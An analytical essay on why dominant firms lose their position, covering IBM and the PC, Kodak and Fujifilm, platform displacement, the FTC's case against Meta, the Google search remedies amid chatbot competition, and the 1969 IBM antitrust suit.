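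Two other explanations contradict each other. Some critics say IBM was too attached to hardware to understand the importance of software. Others say it gave away the industry by letting Microsoft and Intel supply the most important parts. Bresnahan and colleagues reply that IBM had to use outside suppliers to enter the market in time. Apple was preparing a business PC, a new version of CP/M was on its way, and a late IBM machine might have failed to become the standard.

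That is a good defence of the 1980 decision, but using parts that anyone could buy also allowed clone makers to offer compatible machines. When IBM became slow and expensive, its customers could buy clones instead. The open design helps to explain both why the IBM PC succeeded so quickly and why IBM's later mistakes were so damaging.

It is also unclear whether an independent PC unit would have kept the lead. Bresnahan and colleagues call the loss of leadership inevitable after the reorganisation, but they admit that it is extremely difficult to assess what would have happened otherwise. IBM's company history says that its dominance in PCs had "withered" by 1986, only a year after the unit lost its independence. The reorganisation had very little time to do so much damage, even if the unit had been losing its freedom since 1983. The clones might have overtaken a well-run IBM too, perhaps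 a few years later.

The economist Giovanni Dosi, in *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"* (2012), accepts most of this history but objects to treating IBM's choice as a rational response to its costs. He likens this reasoning to that of Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that whatever happens must be for the best. In his view, a company's habits, internal politics and ideas about itself matter more than its incentives. IBM had all the skills it needed to make PCs, but its managers could not quickly change how the company saw itself.

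The history partly supports Dosi. IBM kept few written records of the decision, and Bresnahan and colleagues say the decision may have been a careful calculation, a wasteful political fight, or both. They point out that the mainframe business was booming in the mid-1980s, which gave its managers more power. If the same conflict had come up in 1978, when IBM was seriously worried about DEC, the mainframe side would have had a much weaker case.

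This disagreement matters for judging how far other dominant firms can avoid IBM's fate. If habits and politics were the main problem, better managers might have kept both businesses. Dosi thinks IBM could probably have survived as a kind of holding company that owned both businesses but did not coordinate their strategies. If the shared reputation was the main problem, a holding company might not have been enough, because customers would still have judged the mainframes by the PCs as long as both carried IBM's name.

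### What happened to both markets

IBM set the standard for personal computers for a few years but never had a lasting monopoly in them, and competitors were selling compatible machines for much of that time. Its monopoly or near-monopoly was in mainframes, and the PC did not end it. The serious challenge to mainframes came about a decade after IBM decided to make a PC, and more of it came from makers of minicomputers and workstations (powerful computers for a single user) than from PC companies.

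By the early 1990s smaller systems were taking a large part of the demand for mainframes. IBM's mainframe managers had denied throughout the 1980s that this could happen. IBM lost nearly $16 billion between 1991 and 1993 and hired an outsider, Lou Gerstner, as chief executive. It kept its lead in mainframes, so customers who stayed with them after 1990 still had the same dominant supplier. But the lead was worth much less, and services became the more profitable and faster-growing part of the company. IBM still makes mainframes and introduced a new generation, the z17, in 2025.

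Control of the PC passed to two of IBM's suppliers, Intel and Microsoft. Intel led in processors and later sponsored the internal connection that replaced both the Micro Channel and EISA. Microsoft controlled the operating system. IBM's defeat gave PC buyers a choice of computer makers, but they still depended on dominant firms.

Bresnahan found in 2004 that these new positions were much more secure than the earlier ones. New firms had repeatedly overthrown the leaders during the PC industry's early years. In spreadsheets, VisiCalc lost to Lotus, which then lost to Microsoft's Excel, and in word processing, WordStar lost to WordPerfect, which then lost to Microsoft's Word. In the industry's most important markets, this turnover had stopped about ten years before he wrote. Technical progress had not slowed, and measurements suggested that microchips were improving faster than before, so a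 slowdown in innovation cannot explain why the leaders stopped falling.

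## Why did Kodak fall when it had seen digital photography coming?

The Eastman Kodak Company dominated amateur photography for over a century and filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Its managers had expected digital photography to replace film and spent decades preparing for it, and for a time Kodak led the American market in digital cameras. In the usual account, the managers ignored a digital camera that one of their engineers, Steve Sasson, built in 1975, because they wanted to protect the film business, and other companies took the market. Kodak did not put Sasson's camera on sale, but the rest of that account fits the company's records badly.

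### What Kodak did about digital photography

The most detailed research is a draft paper by two management scholars, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022). They studied company archives, executives' speeches, annual reports and regulatory filings, and interviewed 23 people who had worked at Kodak for an average of nearly 24 years. They listed 24 major decisions between 1972 and 2007 and asked what had shaped them. Former executives have reason to remember their choices kindly, so they checked the interviews against documents from the time.

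Vinokurova and Kapoor found that in 1978 Kodak's forecasters already expected digital technology to replace film sometime in the 2000s. That forecast does not appear in the published version of the research, but it was about right. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002.

Kodak's managers had sensible reasons for not selling Sasson's camera. Its pictures had 10,000 pixels, while a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of about 10 million. The managers also thought the camera would cost too much and few people wanted to look at their photographs on a television. Sony's experience suggests they were right. In 1981 Sony showed a prototype that it hoped to sell for about $660. The camera reached American shops in 1987 at $4,000, when most film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and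 its pictures were still far worse than film.

Kodak kept working on the technology. In 1986 it built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1991 it began selling digital cameras to professionals for $20,000 or more, but sold only 974 in about three years. It also designed a cheaper camera, which Apple launched in 1994 and which sold 80,000 in its first year. One stock analyst estimated in 1992 that electronic photography was costing Kodak $200 million to $400 million a year, and its digital photography business did not break even until 2003. Kodak held the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005.

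The 1978 forecast helped little with timing. A company that expects its main product to disappear in 20 or 30 years still has to decide when to build factories for the next one. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, said that Kodak thought digital photography would arrive quickly and had to find an interim strategy when it did not.

Still, the managers may not have welcomed the change. When Sasson's supervisor asked whether work on the prototype should continue, the head of the division replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." The published paper accepts that the fear of hurting film sales probably influenced some decisions, but rejects it as the sole explanation.

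### Why film was profitable and digital cameras were not

Kodak's founder, George Eastman, sold cameras cheaply so that people would buy film. The price of the cheapest Kodak fell from $25 in 1888 to $1 in 1900, and Eastman expected each camera to use at least twenty rolls. This was a good business only while few other companies could make the film.

*The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016) explains why so few companies could compete with Kodak in film. A factory had to coat a roll of plastic 60 inches wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each of a precise thickness, while the plastic moved at 300 feet a minute. Workers had to splice in new rolls without stopping the line, then cut and package the film, all in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the expertise and the volume to challenge Kodak seriously. Kodak also kept its lead in film after two antitrust consent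 decrees, in 1921 and 1954.

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, knew the company's problems at first hand, but he is also defending decisions that he and his colleagues made. He was one of the 23 people Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

Digital cameras needed none of Kodak's skill in coating film. Their sensors used the same general technology as microprocessors and communications chips, so companies that made chips for other markets gained experience and volume that Kodak could not match. The cameras were also modular, so any company with the money could buy the main parts, which contained most of the difficult engineering, and fit them together. Vinokurova and Kapoor add that an entrant could license the key technology and hire a contract manufacturer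 to build the whole camera. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms had entered the market, with over 250 models between them.

Kodak did own important patents. Almost every colour image sensor uses a filter design that it invented, and it charged other camera makers royalties. The royalties became an important source of income but did not keep competitors out.

In a Lehigh Business interview, *Natalya Vinokurova on What Happened to Kodak?* (2025), Vinokurova said that "absolutely nobody" made money from digital cameras, because doing so took a dominant share of the market and even the largest firm lacked one. That is probably an exaggeration, since *Is Kodak's collapse a closed case?* (Tellier, 2024) mentions Canon as an older camera maker that moved to digital rather successfully. But Kodak was not the only firm with this problem. Sony knew far more about electronics than Kodak did, yet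 Shih describes how its Trinitron televisions, once the leaders in their category, lost their place when other firms could assemble flat-screen sets from standard parts.

Modularity therefore made a leading market share less valuable. Kodak's share of the film market came with power over prices because customers had few alternatives. Kodak later had the country's largest share of digital camera sales, but dozens of rivals could offer similar cameras the next month.

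### The cost of shrinking

Kodak still made most of its profit from film when film sales began to fall in 2001. Shih explains that running the business down slowly and living on the proceeds would have been difficult, because much of the cost of a factory designed for very large volumes stays the same however little it produces.

Suppose a film plant costs $60 million a year to keep open, and each roll costs another $1 to make and sells for $3.

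| Rolls sold (millions) | Cost per roll | Yearly profit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.60 | 140 |
| 50 | $2.20 | 40 |
| 30 | $3.00 | 0 |
| 20 | $4.00 | −20 |

When sales halve, profit falls by more than two-thirds, and the film plant starts losing money while it still has almost a third of its customers. Raising the price would encourage those customers to buy a digital camera.

Kodak could not avoid the problem by making film less often and storing it, because film expires. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film fell below a single production batch. Shorter runs would have wasted more time and material on setup, and smaller machines would have required new investment in a dying product. If Kodak stopped making that type, the photographers who used it, especially professionals, were more likely to switch to digital, which left fewer rolls to cover the factory's costs.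 Film for cinemas covered a huge part of the overhead for some years. Then cinemas switched to digital projection too, and Kodak could not cut its costs fast enough.

Shops also had less reason to stay loyal to Kodak. Film brought a customer in three times: to buy it, to leave it for developing, and to collect the prints. Photo processing was one of the two or three most profitable activities for many chains. As the trade declined, Kodak found it harder to keep its shelf space, and many retailers were just as happy to use Fujifilm's paper and chemicals. Kodak avoided discussing the decline in public for fear of speeding it up. According to Shih, critics mistook this silence for ignorance.

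Kodak also had a separate digital division from the mid-1990s until 2003, when it merged the division with its consumer film business. IBM had earlier ended the independence of its PC unit, with bad results. Some Kodak managers from the film side wanted control of sales channels for digital products, which caused quarrels like those at IBM. But Kodak took the lead in the American digital camera market after the merger, so the quarrels are unlikely to have been the main cause of its failure.

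### Printers, phones and shareholders

Kodak failed to make much money from cameras, so it looked for another product that customers would buy repeatedly, as they had bought film. In 2005 it appointed Antonio Perez, formerly of Hewlett-Packard, as chief executive, and in 2007 it launched a range of home printers. The printers cost about $50 more than competing models, but their ink cost half as much. Kodak expected people who took more pictures to print more of them.

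Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. As phones acquired better cameras and larger screens, most people stopped needing a separate camera. They could also show or send a picture without printing it, so phones hurt both Kodak's digital camera business and the home printer business it had just entered. Kodak was also paying to close film factories. It ran short of cash and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012.

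Kodak's managers saw digital photography coming, but Shih admits that they did not fully recognise how badly it would hurt photo printing. Vinokurova said in the interview that people at Kodak had anticipated something like Facebook and Instagram as early as 1996. If she is right, the company later staked its recovery on customers continuing to print even though some of its own people had foreseen online photo sharing.

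Tellier, a French professor of innovation management, blames the shareholders for part of the failure. He reconstructed events from company announcements and press articles from September 2003 to January 2008. In September 2003 Kodak announced that it would spend $3 billion on digital cameras, printers, photo processing and medical imaging, and would cut its yearly dividend from $1.80 to $0.50 a share to help pay for it. The shares lost 18% of their value that day. About 100 investors who controlled a quarter of the shares organised against the plan, and the corporate raider Carl Icahn got permission to buy a large stake. By December the managers were promising a slower transition that would make more use of film.

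Accounts of Kodak's fall that consider only its managers overlook the shareholders' demand for cash, but the original plan might not have saved the company. Much of the money would have gone into the camera and print businesses, which smartphones were about to damage. Medical imaging looks more promising in hindsight, and Kodak later sold that division. If the new business was never going to earn much, shareholders had good reason to want film's remaining profits for themselves.

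### How Fujifilm survived

Fujifilm depended on film about as heavily as Kodak did. According to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived*, film accounted for 72% of Kodak's revenue and 60% of Fujifilm's in 2000, and for 66% of operating income at both. *Innovating Out of Crisis*, by Fujifilm's chief executive, Komori, puts film's share of Fujifilm's profit that year as high as 70%. Digital cameras destroyed that business within ten years, yet Fujifilm went on to record profits.

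Fujifilm looked for other products that needed its chemistry and its skill in coating thin layers. The best example is TAC, a type of acetate that forms the clear base of photographic film. Liquid-crystal screens also need TAC, and a submission to a Harvard course site credits Fujifilm with 70% of the world market. The company also moved into digital X-ray equipment, endoscopes and skin cream. According to Forrester's *TIER*, the cream used antioxidant technology that Fujifilm had developed to protect its film.

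Kodak had comparable skills and had diversified earlier and on a larger scale. It entered the market for office copiers in 1975 and won more than half of the high-volume segment by 1978. Xerox, the market leader, had a much larger sales force and responded with better machines, and Kodak's share fell below 20% by 1984. In 1988 Kodak bought Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion, hoping to find medicines among the 500,000 chemical compounds it had developed through film research. The purchase raised debt to more than half of Kodak's capital. Fisher later said that the chemical, photography and drug businesses all needed investment but only film produced significant cash.

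Kodak therefore sold Sterling's businesses in 1994 for a total of about $6.2 billion, more than it had paid for them, before accounting for inflation, interest and the money it had invested since. It also spun off Eastman Chemical, which became a major producer of industrial chemicals and plastics, and in 1996 sold its copier sales and service operation. Kodak had therefore given up most of its other sources of income just before film sales collapsed.

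The choice of products seems to explain part of the difference between the two companies. Fujifilm sold TAC, a material it already knew how to make, to manufacturers who needed it. Kodak's ventures required skills it had not learned from making film, such as running clinical trials or repairing copiers in thousands of offices. Shih thinks Kodak could have followed Fujifilm's path, but only by giving up a great consumer business, which its leaders would have found very hard to accept.

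Luck played a part too. Fujifilm did not create the demand for flat screens, which grew out of the same shift to digital technology that was ruining film. In their draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor count the drug company mergers that followed the Sterling purchase as bad luck for Kodak, since the merged rivals could spend far more on research. However, Kodak had chosen to pay 62% more than Sterling's earlier share price and to borrow heavily, which left it little room for bad luck. With only two companies to compare, nobody can say how much of the result was chance.

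Fujifilm's film business collapsed like Kodak's, but the company survived and became a leader in other markets. A firm can therefore lose a dominant position and still prosper.

### The missing profit

IBM and Kodak both saw the new technology coming and invested in it, but IBM had much more to gain. Personal computers made Microsoft and Intel extremely profitable, so IBM would have gained a great deal by keeping control of the PC. Digital cameras offered no comparable profits. By Aghion and Howitt's formula, if leading in digital cameras earned a tenth of what leading in film had earned, and the interest and displacement rates stayed the same, a company that kept its whole lead in the move from film to digital would still lose 90% of the value of its position.

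PCs were modular too, so modularity alone does not explain why they produced so much more profit than digital cameras. PC makers had to buy the operating system from Microsoft and usually the processor from Intel, because most programs needed them, and those two suppliers collected much of the profit. Digital cameras had no such part, because photographs from every brand opened on the same computers and a customer who changed brands lost very little. Kodak's patents were the nearest equivalent, but they earned only licence fees.

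## How have new platforms displaced old ones, and what have courts made of it?

Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with the people who stay, and often loses old photographs and messages too. Economists call these losses switching costs. MySpace, Nokia and BlackBerry all lost leading positions within a few years without a court ordering it, even though platforms usually combine switching costs with network effects, which should make them among the hardest leaders to displace.

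### How users leave a platform

Suppose a user has 100 friends on a social network and values being able to reach each of them at 1 a month. A new network has features worth 20 a month to her even if she uses it alone, but none of her friends have joined. If she has to choose, she stays, because 100 is more than 20. Her friends reason the same way, so nobody moves, although each of them would have 120 instead of 100 if they all moved together.

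The result changes if she can use both networks, which economists call multi-homing. A second account might take time and trouble she values at 5 a month, but the new features are worth 20 to her, so she opens one. Once her friends have done the same, she can reach them on either network and has no reason to keep the old one. The newcomer has a chance only if the old network can't copy the features, because otherwise the second account is worth nothing to her.

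MySpace, the leading American social network in the mid-2000s, lost its users to Facebook. Facebook started at Harvard in 2004, spread to other colleges, and opened to the public in 2006. Most of a student's friends were on the same campus, so a network with a few thousand members could include nearly everyone the student wanted to reach. Both services were free, and people could try Facebook without closing their MySpace pages.

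In mobile phones, the arrival of touchscreen models gave people a reason to reconsider which platform to use. Nokia led the world in smartphones, and BlackBerry was strong among office workers, who liked its keyboard and email. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and the first phone with Google's Android system followed in 2008. Most people replaced their phones every few years anyway, and many chose one of the new models, which soon had far more apps. Apple and Google could both fund their entry with profits from other products, Apple from computers and music players and Google from web search.

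| Firm | Market | Near its peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MySpace | US visits to social networks | about 80% (early 2007) | about 30% (autumn 2009) |
| Nokia | Smartphones sold worldwide | about 50% (2007) | about 3% (2013) |
| BlackBerry | Smartphones sold worldwide | about 20% (2009) | under 1% (2014) |

These are rounded industry estimates, and they don't show how fast the phone market was growing. Nokia sold more smartphones in 2010 than in 2007, although its share had fallen a long way.

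The firms that won have lasted much longer than the ones they displaced. Facebook has been the largest American social network since 2009, and Apple and Google supply the operating systems for nearly all smartphones. Bresnahan found the same pattern in personal computers, where leaders often lost their position in the early years but rarely did afterward.

### The government's case against Facebook

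Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC allowed both purchases but sued the company in late 2020, claiming that it had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had protected it by buying two potential rivals.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Chief Judge James Boasberg recounts the case's slow progress. He dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had merely asserted that Facebook was a monopolist. He allowed a fuller version to proceed in 2022 and sent it to trial in 2024, warning that the FTC faced hard questions. In spring 2025 he heard more than six weeks of evidence without a jury, and on 18 November he ruled for Meta.

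The outcome of the FTC's case against Meta depended on which apps belonged in the market. The FTC counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, because people used them to keep up with friends. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

Boasberg found that Americans now spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, largely short ones by strangers that software had picked. Mobile data had become fast and cheap enough for video, and AI had become good at predicting what each person would like. People had also begun sharing news in group chats instead of public posts. Many users' friend lists were out of date, full of people they had known at college or met once at a party.

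TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and took advantage of all this. Its main feed chooses videos by the viewer's interests, so new users did not have to persuade friends to join. In the example above, the newcomer's features had become worth more than 20, and friends on the old network were no longer worth 100. TikTok has network effects too, since more viewers attract more video makers, but it could build them without first moving whole groups of friends. By early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it each month.

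Meta responded by copying TikTok's format. It added short videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. In one test, Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users, and users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than those who didn't.

### Experiments, outages and a ban

American courts often define a market by imagining one firm that controls a group of products. If the firm could profitably raise the price by about 5%, the group is a market of its own. If too many customers would switch to other products, those products belong in the market too. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked whether Meta could profitably make them about 5% worse. Nobody had measured that directly, so he relied on what people did when an app became costly to use or stopped working.

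The judge gave most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked how 6,000 people used their phones for four weeks. He then offered some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and they cut their use by about two-thirds. He scored each other app by dividing its share of the freed time by its share of the person's phone time before the experiment. If an app had taken up 10% of someone's time and received 27% of the freed hours, it scored 2.7. A score of 1 would mean that the app had received only its usual share.

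| App | Score among people paid to use Facebook less | Score among people paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | n/a |
| Facebook | n/a | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat, which the FTC had put in Meta's market, scored lower than TikTok and YouTube, which it had left out.

Meta's apps went offline for several hours in October 2021, before Reels had caught on. TikTok gained the most user time, followed by YouTube, and Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. In January 2025 TikTok went offline for about half a day, just before a short-lived American ban was due to begin. Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure, and Facebook 10% or 12% more.

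India offered a longer test because its government banned TikTok in 2020 and kept the ban in place. List compared India with a "synthetic control", an average of other countries weighted to match India's use of the apps before the ban. Nine months after the ban, time on Facebook had risen by over 60% in India and had not changed in the comparison group. Time on Instagram had risen by 150%, against about 25% in the comparison group, so Indians were spending about twice as long on it as they otherwise would have.

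Judge Boasberg concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market, which left Meta with about 30% of the time people spent there. The FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54% if YouTube was excluded. Boasberg noted that courts have generally looked for a share of 70% or more before finding a monopoly, and that Meta's share appeared to be falling.

### Objections to the evidence

An outage removes an app completely, whereas the legal test concerns an app that gets slightly worse, as Boasberg admitted. Someone cut off from Instagram for an afternoon may watch videos instead, without thinking of them as a way to keep up with friends. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favours stronger enforcement, complained in an appeal brief that the court had given decisive weight to Meta's experiments.

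The FTC compared Meta to the only supermarket in a town. If the supermarket starts selling pet food, it competes with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. Judge Boasberg replied that users had moved time from Meta's apps to TikTok before Reels existed, so they had accepted TikTok as a replacement for Facebook and Instagram when those apps showed far more posts from friends than they did later.

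The FTC also warned of the "Cellophane fallacy", named after the du Pont case. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look like serious competition. Boasberg thought this mattered little here, because the main burden on users, in place of a price, was advertising, and a group of Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on the app. The FTC had offered no measurements of substitution, so he had little to weigh against Meta's. A better-prepared opponent might have shown that people who mainly wanted news of their friends behaved differently from other users.

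### Judging the monopoly at the time of trial

Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly as of 2025. The agency had sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC argued that it could also act against a past violation that was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that such a system might be sensible but Congress had not enacted it. He accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. He never decided whether Facebook had bought Instagram to avoid competing with it.

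Under this rule, a firm can profit from excluding a rival and then win in court if the case takes long enough. In Aghion and Howitt's model, a monopoly with a displacement rate of 10% a year has a 39% chance of ending within five years (1 − e^(−0.5)). An agency that had a perfect case on the day it sued would therefore lose about two times in five if the trial came five years later, and the defendant would have good reason to delay. The FTC could not take back the profits either, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that section 13(b) does not allow it to recover money. Private plaintiffs can seek damages for past harm, but they normally have only four years to sue.

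The rule also has a reasonable defence, since an injunction governs the future and breaking up a company that already faces strong competition may do its customers little good. The judges in the 2001 Microsoft appeal had a similar worry about ordering remedies for a market that had since changed. But Meta's users might have had still more choice if Instagram had remained independent, and a court that looks only at present competition need not consider that. The rule could also work against defendants. If the American ban on TikTok had lasted, Boasberg might have had to leave Meta's main rival out of the market.

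The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that observers expected it to struggle. Appeal judges normally defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, and market definition is mostly a question of fact. They decide questions of law for themselves, so the FTC has a better chance on the timing rule. *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the agency has argued the trial court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued. Twenty-eight Republican and Democratic states, including Texas, and the District of Columbia support the FTC in a joint brief.

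Meta replied in August that the judge was right to look at the present (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument by 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. In early October, the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*).

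### Google and the chatbots

Google lost its case in August 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta, of the same Washington court as Boasberg, ruled that it had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google had contracts to pay browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default search engine. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. The contracts shut out rivals and kept them from getting the queries they needed to improve their own search engines.

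Mehta then had to choose a remedy while the market was changing. No witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, as a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the April 2025 remedies hearing did. By then tens of millions of people were asking chatbots such as ChatGPT for information they would once have searched for.

Mehta announced his remedies decision on 2 September 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). For six years, Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its AI assistants. It may not make its payments depend on a partner keeping one of these products in place for more than a year. It must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results, and supply them with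 search results and advertisements while they build their own systems.

The government had asked for much more. It wanted Google to sell Chrome, and to sell the Android operating system later if the other measures failed. It also wanted to ban nearly all of Google's payments for distribution. Mehta refused all three requests.

The rise of AI affected some of these decisions more than others. Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome and Android mainly because Google had not used them to impose the illegal contracts. He rejected the ban on payments chiefly because it could hurt Google's partners and their customers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared a ban would put it out of business. Google, meanwhile, might have kept its default position while saving the estimated $20 billion a year it paid Apple.

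AI made Mehta more willing to let the payments continue. He accepted that they would preserve the incentives that had frozen the market. But investors who had once avoided search were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and he hoped the new companies could compete with Google for distribution. He said he might reconsider a ban if competition did not recover. Because of AI, he also extended the restrictions to Google's chatbot, Gemini, so that Google could not use the same kind of contract to dominate the new market.

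Mehta addressed the drafting of the final judgment in a further *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 5 December.

### Have chatbots taken searches from Google?

The evidence at the 2025 hearing was mixed. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and that chatbots were probably the cause. Apple stood to lose billions if Mehta banned Google's payments, so it had an interest in making the threat to Google look serious. A Google executive testified that Gemini, at least, was not taking a significant number of queries from Google's search engine.

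Google had also begun to put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results, and its American search queries then rose by 1.5% to 2%. Google could therefore be losing searches in one browser while gaining them overall.

Google was far behind in chatbots, estimating in March 2025 that its Gemini app received about 140 million queries a day, against 1.2 billion for ChatGPT. But people still used chatbots much less than search engines for shopping or for finding a particular website. Shopping searches matter most to Google's income because companies pay to advertise beside them.

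The number of queries can mislead, because a search engine can lose queries without losing revenue. Suppose that 20 of every 100 searches bring in all of its advertising revenue. If chatbots take 20 of the other 80, it loses a fifth of its queries and none of its revenue. It does lose data that would have helped it improve, and its revenue could fall quickly if chatbots then learn to handle shopping. Witnesses at the hearing expected AI companies to compete for shopping searches.

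All these figures date from spring 2025 or earlier. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the figures are too old to establish how far search has moved to chatbots by late 2026.

Commentators drew opposite lessons from the ruling. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that AI disrupted Google's main business while the court was still deliberating, and that this shows the limits of antitrust in fast-changing markets. But Mehta found that no rival had taken search market share from Google and that no new search engine had entered. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that no AI competitor has a customer base close to Google's, and that Google can promote its AI in every product it owns. That customer base had not made Gemini the leading chatbot by 2025, but it did give Google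 an immediate audience for AI Overviews, which 1.5 billion people were using.

### Why Meta and Google kept their users

MySpace, Nokia and BlackBerry also tried to answer their challengers, but too slowly to keep their users. Meta and Google were quicker, and they could put the new product in front of their existing users. Instagram added Reels to its main feed and other tabs, and Google placed AI summaries above its search results, so users who wanted short videos or a written answer had less reason to go elsewhere.

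TikTok forced Meta to compete. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, and at first accepted lower advertising income because Reels showed fewer advertisements. Users got a product they chose to spend more time on. Schumpeter expected the threat of new products to discipline large firms, but Meta acted only after TikTok had taken some of its users' time.

Meta grew richer even as TikTok reduced its share of people's time. Its advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024, and its projected rate of return rose as its apps came to resemble TikTok. Boasberg took this as a sign that Meta's profits had not come from a monopoly over sharing with friends, since they should have shrunk as that part of the business did. There are other possible explanations, including better-targeted advertising, which he mentions himself. A court concerned with choice and prices can reasonably look no further,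 but Meta's gains still matter to someone worried about how much wealth and influence one company holds.

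## Did the law clear the way for the technology?

The popular accounts of IBM and Kodak leave out the American government, which took both companies to court. It sued IBM in 1969 and kept the case open for 13 years, during which IBM began to sell software separately and brought out the PC. Kodak was under court orders from 1921 until the mid-1990s. If this pressure helped the new products succeed, neither company is a clear example of a monopoly that ended without the law.

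### The suit against IBM

The Justice Department began investigating IBM in January 1967. Press reports at the time put IBM's share of the computer market at about 70% and that of its nearest rival, Honeywell, at 7.4% (Picker, 2019, *The Arc of Monopoly*). The department sued on 17 January 1969, the last business day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, accusing IBM of monopolising "general purpose digital computers", which meant mainframes.

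IBM charged one price for a machine, its programs and its support. The government argued that this bundling left little room for independent software firms, so other computer makers had to write all their own software to compete. It also accused IBM of selling "fighting machines", meant to scare off rivals rather than make a profit, and of announcing products it did not expect to deliver on time.

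IBM's antitrust trial began in 1975 and ran for six years. The government's side alone filled 104,000 pages of transcript. On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Ronald Reagan, dropped the case as "without merit", so no court ever decided whether IBM had broken the law.

Tim Wu, a legal scholar who later advised President Biden on competition policy, accepts in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020) that the government ran its case against IBM badly. But he argues that the case changed IBM's behaviour while the software and PC industries were forming. Wu takes the phrase "policeman at the elbow" from Thurman Arnold, Franklin Roosevelt's antitrust chief. A firm under that kind of scrutiny avoids conduct that might strengthen the case against it, even if the government never wins.

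Wu calls the suit a catalyst and does not claim that it caused everything that followed. But *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (Stapp, 2020) quotes an interview in which he stood by a stronger claim, that Apple would not exist without the IBM case. Apple had been in business for about five years before IBM sold a PC, and Wu's chapter offers no evidence that IBM held back from attacking Apple. The chapter's argument is stronger on software, IBM's contract with Microsoft, and IBM's later refusal to buy part of Microsoft.

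### Why IBM began to sell software separately

IBM announced in December 1968 that it intended to change its pricing. On 23 June 1969 it offered 17 programs for lease on their own and told customers that hardware prices would fall by 3%. The December announcement came six weeks before the government sued, so the suit cannot have caused it, though the investigation, by then almost two years old, could have.

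The best evidence for this is the autobiography of Thomas Watson Jr., the IBM chief executive who made the decision. Watson recalled that IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, told him bundling was a glaring violation of antitrust law and that IBM would lose if it had to defend it. Watson hoped that giving it up would bring a quick settlement. Burton Grad, another IBM insider, supports this account. Massarotto (2024), a second writer who credits antitrust with helping the computer industry, adds that IBM executives talked to senior Justice Department lawyers before they announced the change.

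The economist Richard Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* (2024), replies that IBM was going to unbundle anyway. Programming was taking up a growing share of its budget as hardware became cheaper. Other manufacturers had also begun to sell disk drives and other equipment that plugged into IBM's System/360, and their customers could run IBM's software without paying IBM for it. Pricing software separately would let IBM charge them. Langlois cites the memoir of Watts Humphrey, a senior engineer involved in the decision, who wrote that management acted "for competitive reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit".

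Humphrey's memoir partly supports each side, and Langlois concedes that the threat may have sped up IBM's decision. In a third account, the economist Franklin Fisher and two co-authors attributed the decision mainly to the cost of customer support. Fisher had testified for IBM at the trial, and his book came out before Watson's admission, so it deserves less weight. The testimony favours Wu on why IBM acted in 1968, but leaves open whether IBM would otherwise have acted in 1970 or 1980. Wu also argues that the pending suit stopped IBM from going back to a single price, which matters more the longer IBM would have waited.

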